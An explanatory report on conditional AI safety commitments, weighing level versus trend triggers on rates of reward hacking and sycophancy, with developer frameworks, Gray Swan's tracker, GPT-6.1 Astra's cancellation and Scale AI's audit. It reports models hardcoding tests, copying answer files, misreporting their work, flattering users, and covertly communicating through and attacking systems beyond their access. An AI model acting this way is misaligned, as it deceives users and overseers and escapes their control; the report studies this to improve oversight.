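# Triggering AI safety commitments on rising rates of reward hacking or sycophancy between model generations

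## What conditional commitments are and which behaviors they might watch

A conditional commitment is a promise of the form "if we observe X, we will do Y". AI developers make these promises, also known as if-then commitments, to decide in advance how they will respond if a model proves dangerous in a specified way. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described the usual version in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The developer picks a tripwire, which is a capability that would call for extra protection in any model that had it. The developer then says what the protection must achieve and promises to delay release or further development until the protection is in place.

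Karnofsky's example of a tripwire is the ability to coach a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If a model has that ability, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the coaching. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy or even keep the model.

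Conditional commitments appeal partly because people can agree to the same one even if they disagree about whether or when dangerous models will arrive. People who think such models are coming soon can expect the protections soon too, while skeptics can expect to pay for little more than testing. Karnofsky also suggests leaving a buffer, so that the response begins when tests show a model getting near the tripwire.

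In this version X is a capability, something a model can do when skilled testers try hard to get it out. X could instead be a behavior, something a model tends to do without anyone trying to bring it about, which the field calls a "propensity". The promise is then harder to write, because testers have to measure the model's ordinary conduct, which varies with the tasks and the instructions, rather than its best performance. A bad behavior can also become more common in one release and less common in the next, whereas capabilities tend to persist. A developer therefore has to decide whether to act on how common the behavior is or on whether it is becoming more common.

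### Precursor behaviors

A precursor behavior is a mild, observable misbehavior that developers watch because it may come before more serious misalignment, in which a model works toward ends its developers did not intend. Mild behaviors are practical to watch because they happen often enough to count. Sabotage by an AI system would hopefully be rare, and a system capable of it might also hide it, whereas cheating on programming exercises is not rare and is usually not well hidden. Whether an increase in mild misbehavior predicts the serious kind is an open question. A conditional commitment can still be reasonable despite this uncertainty if the response is proportionate, since a promise to investigate needs much less evidence than a promise to stop training.

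Reward hacking means getting a high score, or passing a check, in a way the task setter did not intend. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program scores a model's attempts and high-scoring behavior is made more likely. Suppose a user asks a coding agent (a model that can write and run programs) for a function that calculates shipping costs, and supplies three tests, each with a parcel weight and the correct price. After failing to get the calculation right, the agent hardcodes the expected outputs, which means it writes a function that recognizes the three weights and returns the three prices. The function passes every test but is useless for any other weight. An agent that hands over a broken function and admits that it is broken has failed at the task but has not hacked the reward.

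In a real case from October 2025, OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite publicly available data. The model could not find what it needed, so it uploaded its own file to a temporary hosting service and later tried to cite that file as its source, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's own interests. For example, a user asks which of two numbers is larger, and the model answers correctly. When the user objects without giving a reason, the model apologizes and switches to the wrong answer. Changing the answer would have been right if the user had pointed out a real mistake, so a test for sycophancy has to hold the facts fixed and vary only the social pressure. A model can also be sycophantic without changing an answer, for instance by praising a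 poor business plan. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggests in its risk framework that sycophancy may result from training models directly on what people prefer to hear.

### Rates, levels and trends

The rate of a behavior is the share of test attempts in which it appears. A level trigger fires when the rate passes a fixed value. A trend trigger fires when the rate rises by a stated amount compared with one or more earlier models, called reference models.

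A level trigger and a trend trigger can be met at different times. In a hypothetical example, a developer releases models A, B and C in that order and gives each the same 500 coding tasks. Its level trigger is a rate above 10%, and its trend trigger is a rise of at least 4 percentage points from the previous model.

| Model | Attempts with reward hacking | Rate | Level trigger | Trend trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
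| A | 15 of 500 | 3% | does not fire | no earlier model |
| B | 40 of 500 | 8% | does not fire | fires (up 5 points) |
| C | 55 of 500 | 11% | fires | does not fire (up 3 points) |

The trend trigger fires for model B, while the behavior is still below the level that worried the developer. It doesn't fire for model C, the worst of the three, because C is only a little worse than B. It would fire if C were compared with model A, because C's rate is 8 points higher than A's. The choice of reference model therefore matters as much as the size of the step, and so does the choice to measure the rise in points or as a ratio. A rule that fired whenever the rate doubled would fire for B, whose rate is nearly three times A's, but it would also fire for a later model whose rate rose from 0.2% to 0.4%, which is one extra attempt in 500.

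### What developers have promised so far

Developers usually publish their conditional commitments inside longer documents on severe risks. The first such document appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organization that tests AI models, lists what these documents have in common. Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

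None of the three best-known frameworks has a trigger based on the rate of reward hacking or sycophancy. This is true of Anthropic's policy as of July 2026 and of the thresholds that METR quotes from version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. All three companies do address misbehavior, but in different ways.

Google DeepMind bases its misalignment thresholds, which it labels exploratory, on a model's reasoning ability. A model reaches the lower threshold when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can no longer rule out its seriously undermining human control. A model could reach that threshold without ever cheating, or cheat constantly but too clumsily to reach it.

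OpenAI sets thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It puts misbehavior on a separate list of "research categories", which includes sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use, so the tests are misleading) and undermining safeguards. It defines both by what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI says it keeps the list separate because these areas either need more research before they can be measured rigorously or don't directly cause harm by themselves.

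That framework may soon change. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, after an upcoming model, Astra, neared the critical threshold for cyber capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that the company was applying extra controls during reinforcement learning to discourage reward hacking and deception. These controls are standing precautions and are not triggered by a measured rate. In September, OpenAI published rules for disclosing misalignment incidents. According to The Indian Express, the rules have researchers report an incident to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. This is a conditional commitment based on observed misbehavior, but a single incident triggers it, and OpenAI said it still had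 to develop more objective criteria for disclosure. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing and close monitoring of behavior among the company's measures for models in internal use.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with something close to Karnofsky's design. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company at first matched each capability level with required protections and promised to pause if it could not supply them in time. The trigger was a capability even when the concern was misbehavior. In a February 10, 2026 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) explained that it would have to make a written case about misalignment risks if a model could automate a certain amount of AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but conceded that this was getting hard to rule out and published a report on the risk of sabotage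 anyway. It had already promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That promise compares new models with an earlier one, but the comparison is of capability.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) commits the company to describing its models' propensities in regular Risk Reports. It also commits the company to publishing an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those of every model it has already publicly analyzed. This second commitment is the closest the policy comes to a trigger based on trends in misbehavior, since it compares a new model with earlier ones. But it compares the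 company's overall judgments of risk, and it requires only that the company publish an analysis.

xAI is the exception. It did set a number for a misbehavior, as METR's survey records: its criterion for releasing a model is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. This is a level trigger, and a very forgiving one. A model that lied on 49% of the items would pass, even if its predecessor had lied on 10%. xAI also lists a sycophancy test among those it may use, with no threshold attached, though it plans to add more thresholds.

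Regulators allow triggers of this kind but do not require them. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities.

All three leading developers use comparisons over time for one purpose, to detect an acceleration of AI research. Google DeepMind has a threshold for AI progress speeding up substantially from historical rates, and one of OpenAI's critical thresholds is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is the most detailed. The company must observe or expect progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without much help from AI, over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling. Anthropic revised this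 definition twice between February and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic has since concluded that the threshold has been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10, 2026, in which the company bases that conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. In the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, and called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but an outsider would struggle to check either. A trigger based on reward hacking would at least start with a behavior that testers can count.

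### Generations six weeks apart

Anthropic's policy does not define "generation". For a trend trigger, a generation has to be a model release that counts as a new point in the series, and it is no longer obvious which releases count. OpenAI's framework gives an example instead of a definition, the step from its model o1 to its model o3. OpenAI says a fivefold speed-up would shorten such a step to about four weeks, which implies that it normally takes about twenty. Claude Opus 4.8 came out about six weeks after Claude Opus 4.7.

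The spacing between releases changes how much of an increase a given rule allows over a year. If a developer's rate of reward hacking rises by 3.9 points with every release, the invented trigger above, with its 4-point step, never fires. The rate would climb by about 10 points in a year with a release every twenty weeks, and by more than 30 with a release every six weeks.

Testing also takes time. Anthropic once required a comprehensive assessment of its models every three months, but in 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one led teams to test more often but less thoroughly. Counting instances of one behavior takes much less work than assessing every dangerous capability, so doing it every six weeks may be workable. However, investigating why the rate rose could easily take longer than six weeks, and the next model would then arrive before the developer understood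 the last one. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months and deliberately doesn't tie them to releases, so at the Opus pace two to four new models could appear between reports.

Version numbers do not settle which models count as separate generations. A small update may share nearly all of its training with the model it replaces, or it may include a change aimed at the behavior being monitored. Developers also sell several lines of models at once, so the natural predecessor of Claude Mythos 5.2 could be an earlier Mythos or the most recent Opus. Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, go through a full round of tests but are not released. Anthropic's baseline of three generations would cover about eighteen weeks at the spacing of the two Opus models, and more than a year at the spacing of o1 and o3.

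## Whether to trigger on a level, a rise or both

A level trigger doesn't require counting generations, because it applies to each model separately. A developer that promises to hold back any model that cheats on more than 5% of its test tasks can apply the promise to a major release, a small update or a model that never leaves the company. A trend trigger depends on the choice of an earlier model for comparison, but it can fire while the rate is still low.

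### The case for a level

The main argument for triggering on a level is that the harm a model does depends on how often it misbehaves, whatever its predecessor did. Suppose a company uses a coding agent on its payroll software and can afford to repair the agent's bad changes if they make up no more than 5% of the total. The company can live with a model that cheats on 3% of tasks but not with one that cheats on 30%, whether the rate has been going up or down.

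A level also doesn't depend on how the previous model did. Under a trend trigger, a developer whose last model cheated on 60% of tasks can release another that cheats on 60% without breaking its commitment, so the earlier bad result gives it leeway. A level applies even to a developer's first model, and an outsider needs only one number to check it.

Sehwag and Siegel (2025), in *Crumbling Under Pressure*, take something close to this view. They describe PropensityBench, a test that offers a model a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful shortcut that works. Under pressure, the models they tested took the shortcut 46.9% of the time on average, which Sehwag and Siegel call far from "the near-zero safety required for real-world deployment". "Near-zero" is a level, though an imprecise one, and it makes no reference to earlier models. xAI's limit on dishonesty is also a level, and although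 it covers a different behavior, it is far looser, allowing any rate below 1 in 2.

PropensityBench also shows that one model can have several rates, which is the main weakness of triggering on a level. OpenAI's o3 took the harmful shortcut 2.2% of the time under no pressure and 10.5% under the most pressure. When the researchers also gave the dangerous tool a harmless-sounding name, such as "use_synthetic_data" in place of "use_fake_data", the rate rose to 40.3%. Under a 5% limit, o3 would pass at the first rate and fail at the other two.

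Rates of reward hacking vary similarly with the test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces a table of METR's results on a task where METR changed only the instructions. The rate was 80% with the original wording, 70% when METR added "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when METR asked for only methods the task's designer likely intended.

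The measured rate also depends on how testers look for hacking. For METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), staff first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores on one set of tasks. They then read every run in the three task families where they had found cheating and found far more, because many attempts had failed and so had not produced a high score. A developer could therefore report a low rate or a much higher one from the same runs, depending on whether it counted failed attempts.

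Published figures are hard to compare for the same reason. According to Rogero, METR found Claude Opus 4.6 trying to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one test, while the coding company Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on another test had retrieved a known answer. METR's percentage includes failed attempts, which Cursor's leaves out. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, five models all tried to cheat when the British government's AI testing institute gave them a set of hacking challenges, and the figure for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%.

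A promise to stay under 5% therefore means little until the developer names the test, the instructions and the method of counting. Even then, the rate is only a rough guide to whether the harm is tolerable. Most of these tests are designed to elicit the behavior, so a 5% rate in the test may correspond to a much lower rate in ordinary use, or to a higher one if users give the model harder tasks than the testers did.

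### The case for a rise

No developer or researcher appears to have published a proposal for a trend trigger on reward hacking or sycophancy. Advocates of such a trigger have to draw on arguments made for other purposes.

One argument for triggering on a rise is that the developer doesn't need to know what rate is safe, only that more cheating is worse than less. If experts can't agree whether the safe rate is near zero or just under half, a developer that sets the trigger at 5% is guessing. Comparing a model with the previous one also depends less on the accuracy of the test. If a test exaggerates cheating threefold for every model, rates that should be 3% and 6% come out as 9% and 18%, which is still a doubling.

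This works only if the test distorts the results for both models in the same way, and it often may not. Rogero found that results differ between tests even on whether more capable models hack more or less. Cursor reported that more capable models generally hack more, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. ImpossibleBench, which gives models programming tests that they can pass only by cheating, showed the same pattern, but with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception. A third test, SpecBench, showed more capable models hacking less. These studies rank models by capability and don't follow one developer's releases in order, so they can't show that a trend trigger would have misfired. But they suggest that a developer free to choose its test could find one on which its new model looks better.

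Anthropic warns of a related problem in its own audits, in which researchers search for situations that make models misbehave. The researchers often tailor a situation to the model they are working with, so another model may misbehave less often partly because nobody has found the version that would affect it. A test built around an old model could therefore make a new one look like an improvement even if it isn't.

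A stronger argument for watching rises is that a model that cheats successfully during training learns to cheat more. Rogero cites an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, made what the user wanted conflict with what the automatic grader would reward. The model, a version of o3, increasingly favored the grader as training went on. A rise from 1% to 3% does little harm by itself, but it may mean that the training process is rewarding the wrong behavior and may do so again in the next round. The developer can fix the process more easily before training another model the same way.

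OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows the risk of treating an early sign of misbehavior as a one-off. According to Rogero, its models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, at first to pass messages to each other and later to take control of it. OpenAI noticed in early July when the system crashed. It revoked the models' access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued the training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and shortly afterward they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests. A trend trigger might not have helped, since OpenAI didn't know about the behavior and had no rate to compare. But the case does support investigating why models misbehave, as well as blocking the method they used.

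The blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores from one model to the next mean developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading over time and the challenge gets harder as models improve. Rogero supports part of this argument, reporting that models that don't hack on standard tasks may start again on harder versions. If the tasks stay the same while the models improve, the rate may stay near zero because the models no longer need to cheat. Neither a level nor a trend trigger can correct for that unless the developer adds harder tasks, which would make the new rates impossible to compare directly with earlier ones.

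### Four series under three rules

The table below applies three rules to four series of rates, each covering successive models. The level rule fires when the rate is above 5%, the rise rule fires when the rate has at least doubled since the previous model, and the combined rule fires when either of them does. The third series comes from a study described in the next section, and the other three are invented.

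| Series | Rates | Level rule | Rise rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and flat | 62%, 61%, 63% | fires for all three | never fires | fires for all three |
| Low and tripling | 0.2%, 0.6%, 1.8% | never fires | fires for the second and third | fires for the second and third |
| Up and down | 24%, 73%, 11% | fires for all three | fires for the second | fires for all three |
| Slow climb | 2.0%, 2.4%, 2.9%, 3.5%, 4.1% | never fires | never fires | never fires |

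The rise rule does not trigger on the high and flat series, in which the model cheats on most of its tasks. A rate of 62% cannot double, so no result from the next model could have triggered the rule. More generally, a doubling rule cannot trigger for any developer whose current model cheats more than half the time. A rule stated in percentage points could trigger at these rates, but it would still miss a change from 62% to 63%.

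The level rule catches this series, but its usefulness depends on the promised response. If the developer has promised not to release any model above 5%, each alarm blocks a release. If it has promised only to investigate, it learns nothing from the second and third alarms that it didn't learn from the first, and its staff may start to ignore them, as people tend to do with constant alarms.

In the low and tripling series, the rise rule fires but the level rule does not, even though the rate of cheating increases ninefold. If the tripling continued, the fourth model would cheat on 5.4% of tasks and the level rule would fire, two releases after the rise rule first did. If releases were six weeks apart, the rise rule would give twelve weeks' more warning, which may be enough to find a fault in training before the company builds two more models on it. The warning could also be false, because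 in a test of 500 attempts the first alarm would be based on two extra cases of cheating.

In the up and down series, the level rule treats a model at 11% the same as one at 73%. The rise rule picks out the model at 73%, which most needs explaining, but does not fire for the next one, which still cheats on 11% of its tasks. The fall also changes what counts as a rise afterward. A fourth model at 22% would trigger the rule, because 22 is twice 11, although it would cheat less than the first model did. If the third model had been at 70%, the rule would still not have fired, because 70 is less than 73. Comparing each model only with the one before it is therefore harsh on a developer that has just improved and lenient on one that has just got worse.

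The slow climb triggers none of the three rules. The rate rises by about 20% with each release and more than doubles over four releases, but no single step comes close to doubling it and no model reaches 5%. If the climb continued at this pace, the sixth model would be at 4.9%, and the level rule would trigger only for the seventh. Even a rate that started at 0.3% and rose by 90% with each release would increase thirteenfold in four steps, to 3.9%, without triggering any of the rules.

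A developer can catch a slow climb by comparing each new model with an older one as well as with the one just before it. A rule that fired when the rate had doubled since any of the previous four models would catch the fifth model in the series, because 4.1% is more than twice 2.0%. However, the developer would have to keep older results comparable with new ones for longer.

A developer could also require both conditions, so that the rule fires only when the rate is above 5% and has doubled. This would reduce false alarms, but in the four series the rule would fire only once, for the model at 73%. It would miss the model that cheats 63% of the time and the one whose rate has risen ninefold. The two conditions detect different problems, so a rule that requires both misses most of what each would detect alone.

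It makes more sense to attach a different response to each trigger. A rise at a low level is evidence that something has changed in training, so the developer should find out what. If the level is high, the model is probably unfit for some uses, and the developer should restrict it or hold it back. A developer that promised to stop a release over a rise from 0.2% to 0.6% would probably break that promise the first time it applied, while a promise only to investigate would be too weak for a model at 63%.

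### Falling rates and rising incidents

All of these rules use rates, and a rate can fall while the number of incidents grows. Suppose a model cheats on 4% of tasks and users give it a million tasks a month, which makes 40,000 incidents. The developer's next model cheats on 2% of tasks, but it is cheaper and more useful, so people give it four million tasks a month and incidents rise to 80,000. The level rule never fires, and the change counts as an improvement under the rise rule.

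This weakens the claim that a level measures tolerable harm. If the developer thinks society should tolerate at most 40,000 incidents a month, the highest acceptable rate is 40,000 divided by the number of tasks a month, which is 4% at a million tasks and 1% at four million. A level that tracked harm would have to fall as usage grew, and a developer might find that hard to promise.

The calculation also needs a rate from real use, and few exist. Rogero reports one from Transluce, a research organization that searched transcripts of people working with coding agents for cases where the agent lied about its success or weakened the checks on its work. Transluce found cases it considered flagrant or highly consequential in nearly 2% of the sessions. At that rate, nearly 20,000 of every million sessions would contain such a case.

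Rates also don't measure how serious each incident is. Rogero argues that the evidence for more sophisticated hacking is much clearer than the evidence for more frequent hacking, and that models may cheat more severely when testers block the easy routes. A model hardcoding the answers to three tests counts as one hacked task, and so does a group of models breaking into another company's servers to look for answers. A developer could halve the rate by blocking the simple cheats and still be left with the most worrying ones. Counting severe cases separately would help, and the developer could set a lower limit for them.

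### Gray Swan's comparison of developers

Rates differ so much between developers that the choice of trigger determines which ones would have to act. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of how models behave on 17 tests, one of which measures reward hacking. Most public figures on misbehavior come from the developers themselves. Gray Swan does private work for AI companies, but it pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control over the results.

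The test has 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, gives the following rates.

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking | 5% level rule | Rate at which a successor would count as doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | does not fire | 1.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | does not fire | 8.2% |
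| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | does not fire | 8.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | fires | impossible |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | fires | impossible |

The last two columns apply the rules from the invented series. Under the doubling rule, OpenAI would have to act if its next model cheated on 1.6% of tasks, while xAI and Google DeepMind would never have to act, however much worse their next models became. A level gives the opposite result, which is more sensible on these figures. Three models pass the 5% rule. This is evidence that developers can meet it, at least on this test, and it answers the objection that nobody knows how to build a model that meets a strict level.

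The figures need some caution because published accounts of them differ. Gray Swan's announcement attributes the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%, to five OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra. Press reports, such as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first and say the two companies took the top seven places. Gray Swan may have added models around the time of the launch, which would explain the difference, but a commitment that relied on the tracker would have to specify which edition to use.

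Neither the announcement nor the press coverage gives the number of runs per scenario. With one run per scenario, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies at least about five runs per scenario. If there were only five, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated once in 125 attempts, and one more instance would have doubled its rate. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to this kind of chance variation.

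The comparison also mixes different kinds of models. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of Google's lighter models, while GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's most capable release, so the table doesn't show how the companies' best models compare. A good result on one behavior is also weak evidence of a good result on another. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* points out that results vary with the type of test, and two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they were reading. A general safety score could hide reward hacking, so a developer that wants to watch for it has to set a trigger on that behavior specifically.

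The tracker is too new to show trends. If Gray Swan runs the same 25 scenarios on each new model, it will eventually have a series that no developer controls. Zico Kolter, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Public comparison may push developers near the bottom of the table to improve, but it puts little pressure on the developer in first place, whose rate could triple to 2.4% without losing its lead over Anthropic's two models. A trend trigger would be most useful for a developer in that position.

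### OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has already canceled a model over its behavior, and the reports describe the decision in terms of both a level and a rise. On September 28, 2026, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the news first, and most other accounts rely on its interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

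Some of the reporting suggests a comparison with the previous model. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always describe its actions accurately. It also reports that Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* calls the change a "regression".

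Jain's own explanation sounds more like a level trigger. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for how it told users about its work. Jain added that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Earlier that month, OpenAI had similarly written that models with advanced cyber capabilities need "a very high standard for alignment", but it did not give a number.

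Both descriptions can be true, since a model can fall below a bar because it is worse than the last one. The model that OpenAI released instead gives better evidence about which mattered. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and its system card, which thezvi quotes, describes it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That is a rise in dishonest or at least incomplete reporting, the same broad area in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it was investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

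So OpenAI was not following a rule that no model may be worse than its predecessor. It may have set a level that GPT-6.1 Astra missed and GPT-6.2 Astra met, or it may have tolerated small rises and refused large ones. It may also have had no rule and judged each case separately, which would fit Jain's remark that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. Digital Trends describes one such trade-off, in which the canceled model had become better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up, but OpenAI found it hard to train for that persistence while keeping the model within its permitted scope.

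These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, though a level is the simplest reading of Jain's words.

The public reports leave out most of what an outsider would need to decide, including each model's rate, the names of the two evaluations, the threshold, and whether OpenAI set that threshold before or after seeing the results. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* does report that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behavior. Those are sensible responses to promise in advance, but OpenAI does not appear to have been keeping a published commitment, because none of the thresholds in version 2 of its framework concerned deception.

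The choice of reference model also affects how bad the result looks. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse than GPT-6 Astra but still better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a comparison with the older model would then have shown an improvement.

The same problem came up with the next release. OpenAI's system card compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last public Astra model, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* makes the same comparison when it reports capability gains. If OpenAI had used the canceled model as the reference, the rise in omitted obstacles might have looked like a fall. A trend trigger should therefore exclude canceled models as references, because otherwise a developer could make any release look like progress by first testing a worse model.

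## Keeping measurements comparable from one model to the next

A developer has to measure the new model and the reference model in the same way. Between releases, it may change the tasks, the instructions, the time allowed for reasoning, or the harness (the software that gives a model its tools, files and network access during a test). It may also switch to a new judge model (the language model that reads transcripts and labels the behavior) or calculate the rate as a share of a different total. Any of these changes can create a false rise in the measured rate or hide a real one.

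Changing the tasks can greatly change the measured rate of reward hacking. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set consisting mostly of software tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may be because the model could see how RE-Bench would score its work. A developer that tested o3 on RE-Bench and an identical successor on HCAST could have reported a 98% fall in reward hacking.

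### How Scale AI's audit identified cheating

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, published an audit of 3,810 runs in which a model had passed a task. The runs come from 29 cohorts, each made up of one model's results on one of five tests of programming and other computer work. They left out failed runs because they wanted to know whether the models had earned their passes.

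First, a simple program scanned each transcript for warning signs, such as commands that read a project's change history or contacted outside websites. A judge model then read the transcript and labeled the pass as legitimate, unearned or a violation. A second judge challenged that label. If the first judge had called the pass legitimate, the second looked for a violation without seeing the first verdict. If the first had called it unearned, the second checked whether the cited evidence supported that label. When the two disagreed, another model chose the final label. Disagreements changed the label in 7.9% of cases.

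The judges called a pass a violation only with evidence that the model had knowingly used a specific method to bypass or deceive the check, and that the method affected the grade or was meant to. In one confirmed violation, Claude Fable 5 downloaded a test file written by a project's own developers, then submitted a copy. The same model also received a pass after writing seven working tests but putting them in the wrong file. Luo and colleagues counted that pass as unearned but not as a violation.

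This distinction affects the size of the measured trend. On SWE-bench Pro, a test drawn from real software projects, GPT-5.1 Codex had 2 violations and 29 other unearned passes in 104 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had 71 violations and 2 other unearned passes. Violations rose about 36-fold, while unearned passes of both kinds rose only from 30% to 70% of tasks. The requirement to show intent could also hide a rise. If a new model wrote less about its reasons, the judges would have less evidence that it cheated knowingly and would put some of its violations in the milder category. A developer should track both counts.

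The evidence that the judges were accurate is weak. Two authors independently labeled 39 runs and chose the same one of three labels for 31 of them. The judge models agreed with them on all 31, but that comparison leaves out the eight harder runs, on which the authors disagreed. On the simpler question of whether a pass was legitimate, the authors agreed in 34 cases. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25 out of 1, although kappa tends to be low when most cases have the same label. Whenever the two disagreed, the same one was harsher. A developer that replaced a lenient judge with a harsh one could therefore see the measured rate rise even if the model had not changed.

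### The rise and fall on SWE-bench Pro

The largest changes in the audit are on SWE-bench Pro. In the table below, a task counts as a violation if the model cheated in at least one passing attempt.

| Model | Attempts per task | Tasks tested | Tasks passed | Tasks compared | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 70 | 66 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 70 | 52 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
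| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 70 | 36 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 104 | 96 | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The Claude rates are the "up and down" series from the comparison of trigger rules above. No model's rate went above 13% on the other four tests, so a developer using only those tests would have seen a much smaller problem. The table is also a poor basis for comparing the companies, because the Claude models worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, while the OpenAI models worked in SWE-agent, an open-source harness, on a different sample of tasks.

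Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and the other models had one. A task counted as a violation if any attempt at it was bad, so Opus 4.7 had more chances to add each task to its total. Its 12 violations could have come from as few as 12 of 147 attempts, or 8%, so the rise to Fable 5 may be larger than the table suggests. Unequal numbers of attempts can also make the measured rate rise when behavior hasn't changed. If a model cheats independently in 10% of attempts, its rate per task is 10% with one attempt and about 27% with three.

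### Tasks that drop out of the count

Luo and colleagues calculate their rates over tasks that the models passed. This is a problem when a model stops cheating, because it may fail the task, which is then left out of the count rather than recorded as an honest result.

This happened with the Claude models. Fable 5 cheated on 36 of its 49 compared tasks. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. Without those 13 tasks, Fable 5 cheated on 24 of 36, or 66.7% instead of 73.5%. Selection explains about 7 points of the 62-point fall. The remaining 56 points are a fall on the same 36 tasks.

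The selection effect is even smaller for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra passed eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if Sol had cheated on all eight, its cheating rate on the other 96 would have been 66%, so selection explains almost none of the fall to zero.

The earlier rise, from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5, depends much more on the denominator. The next table gives three rates for each model, calculated from the audit's counts.

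| Denominator | Opus 4.7 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks tested | 22 of 70 (31%) | 39 of 70 (56%) | 4 of 70 (6%) |
| All tasks the model passed | 22 of 66 (33%) | 39 of 52 (75%) | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| Tasks compared in the audit | 12 of 49 (24%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 4 of 36 (11%) |

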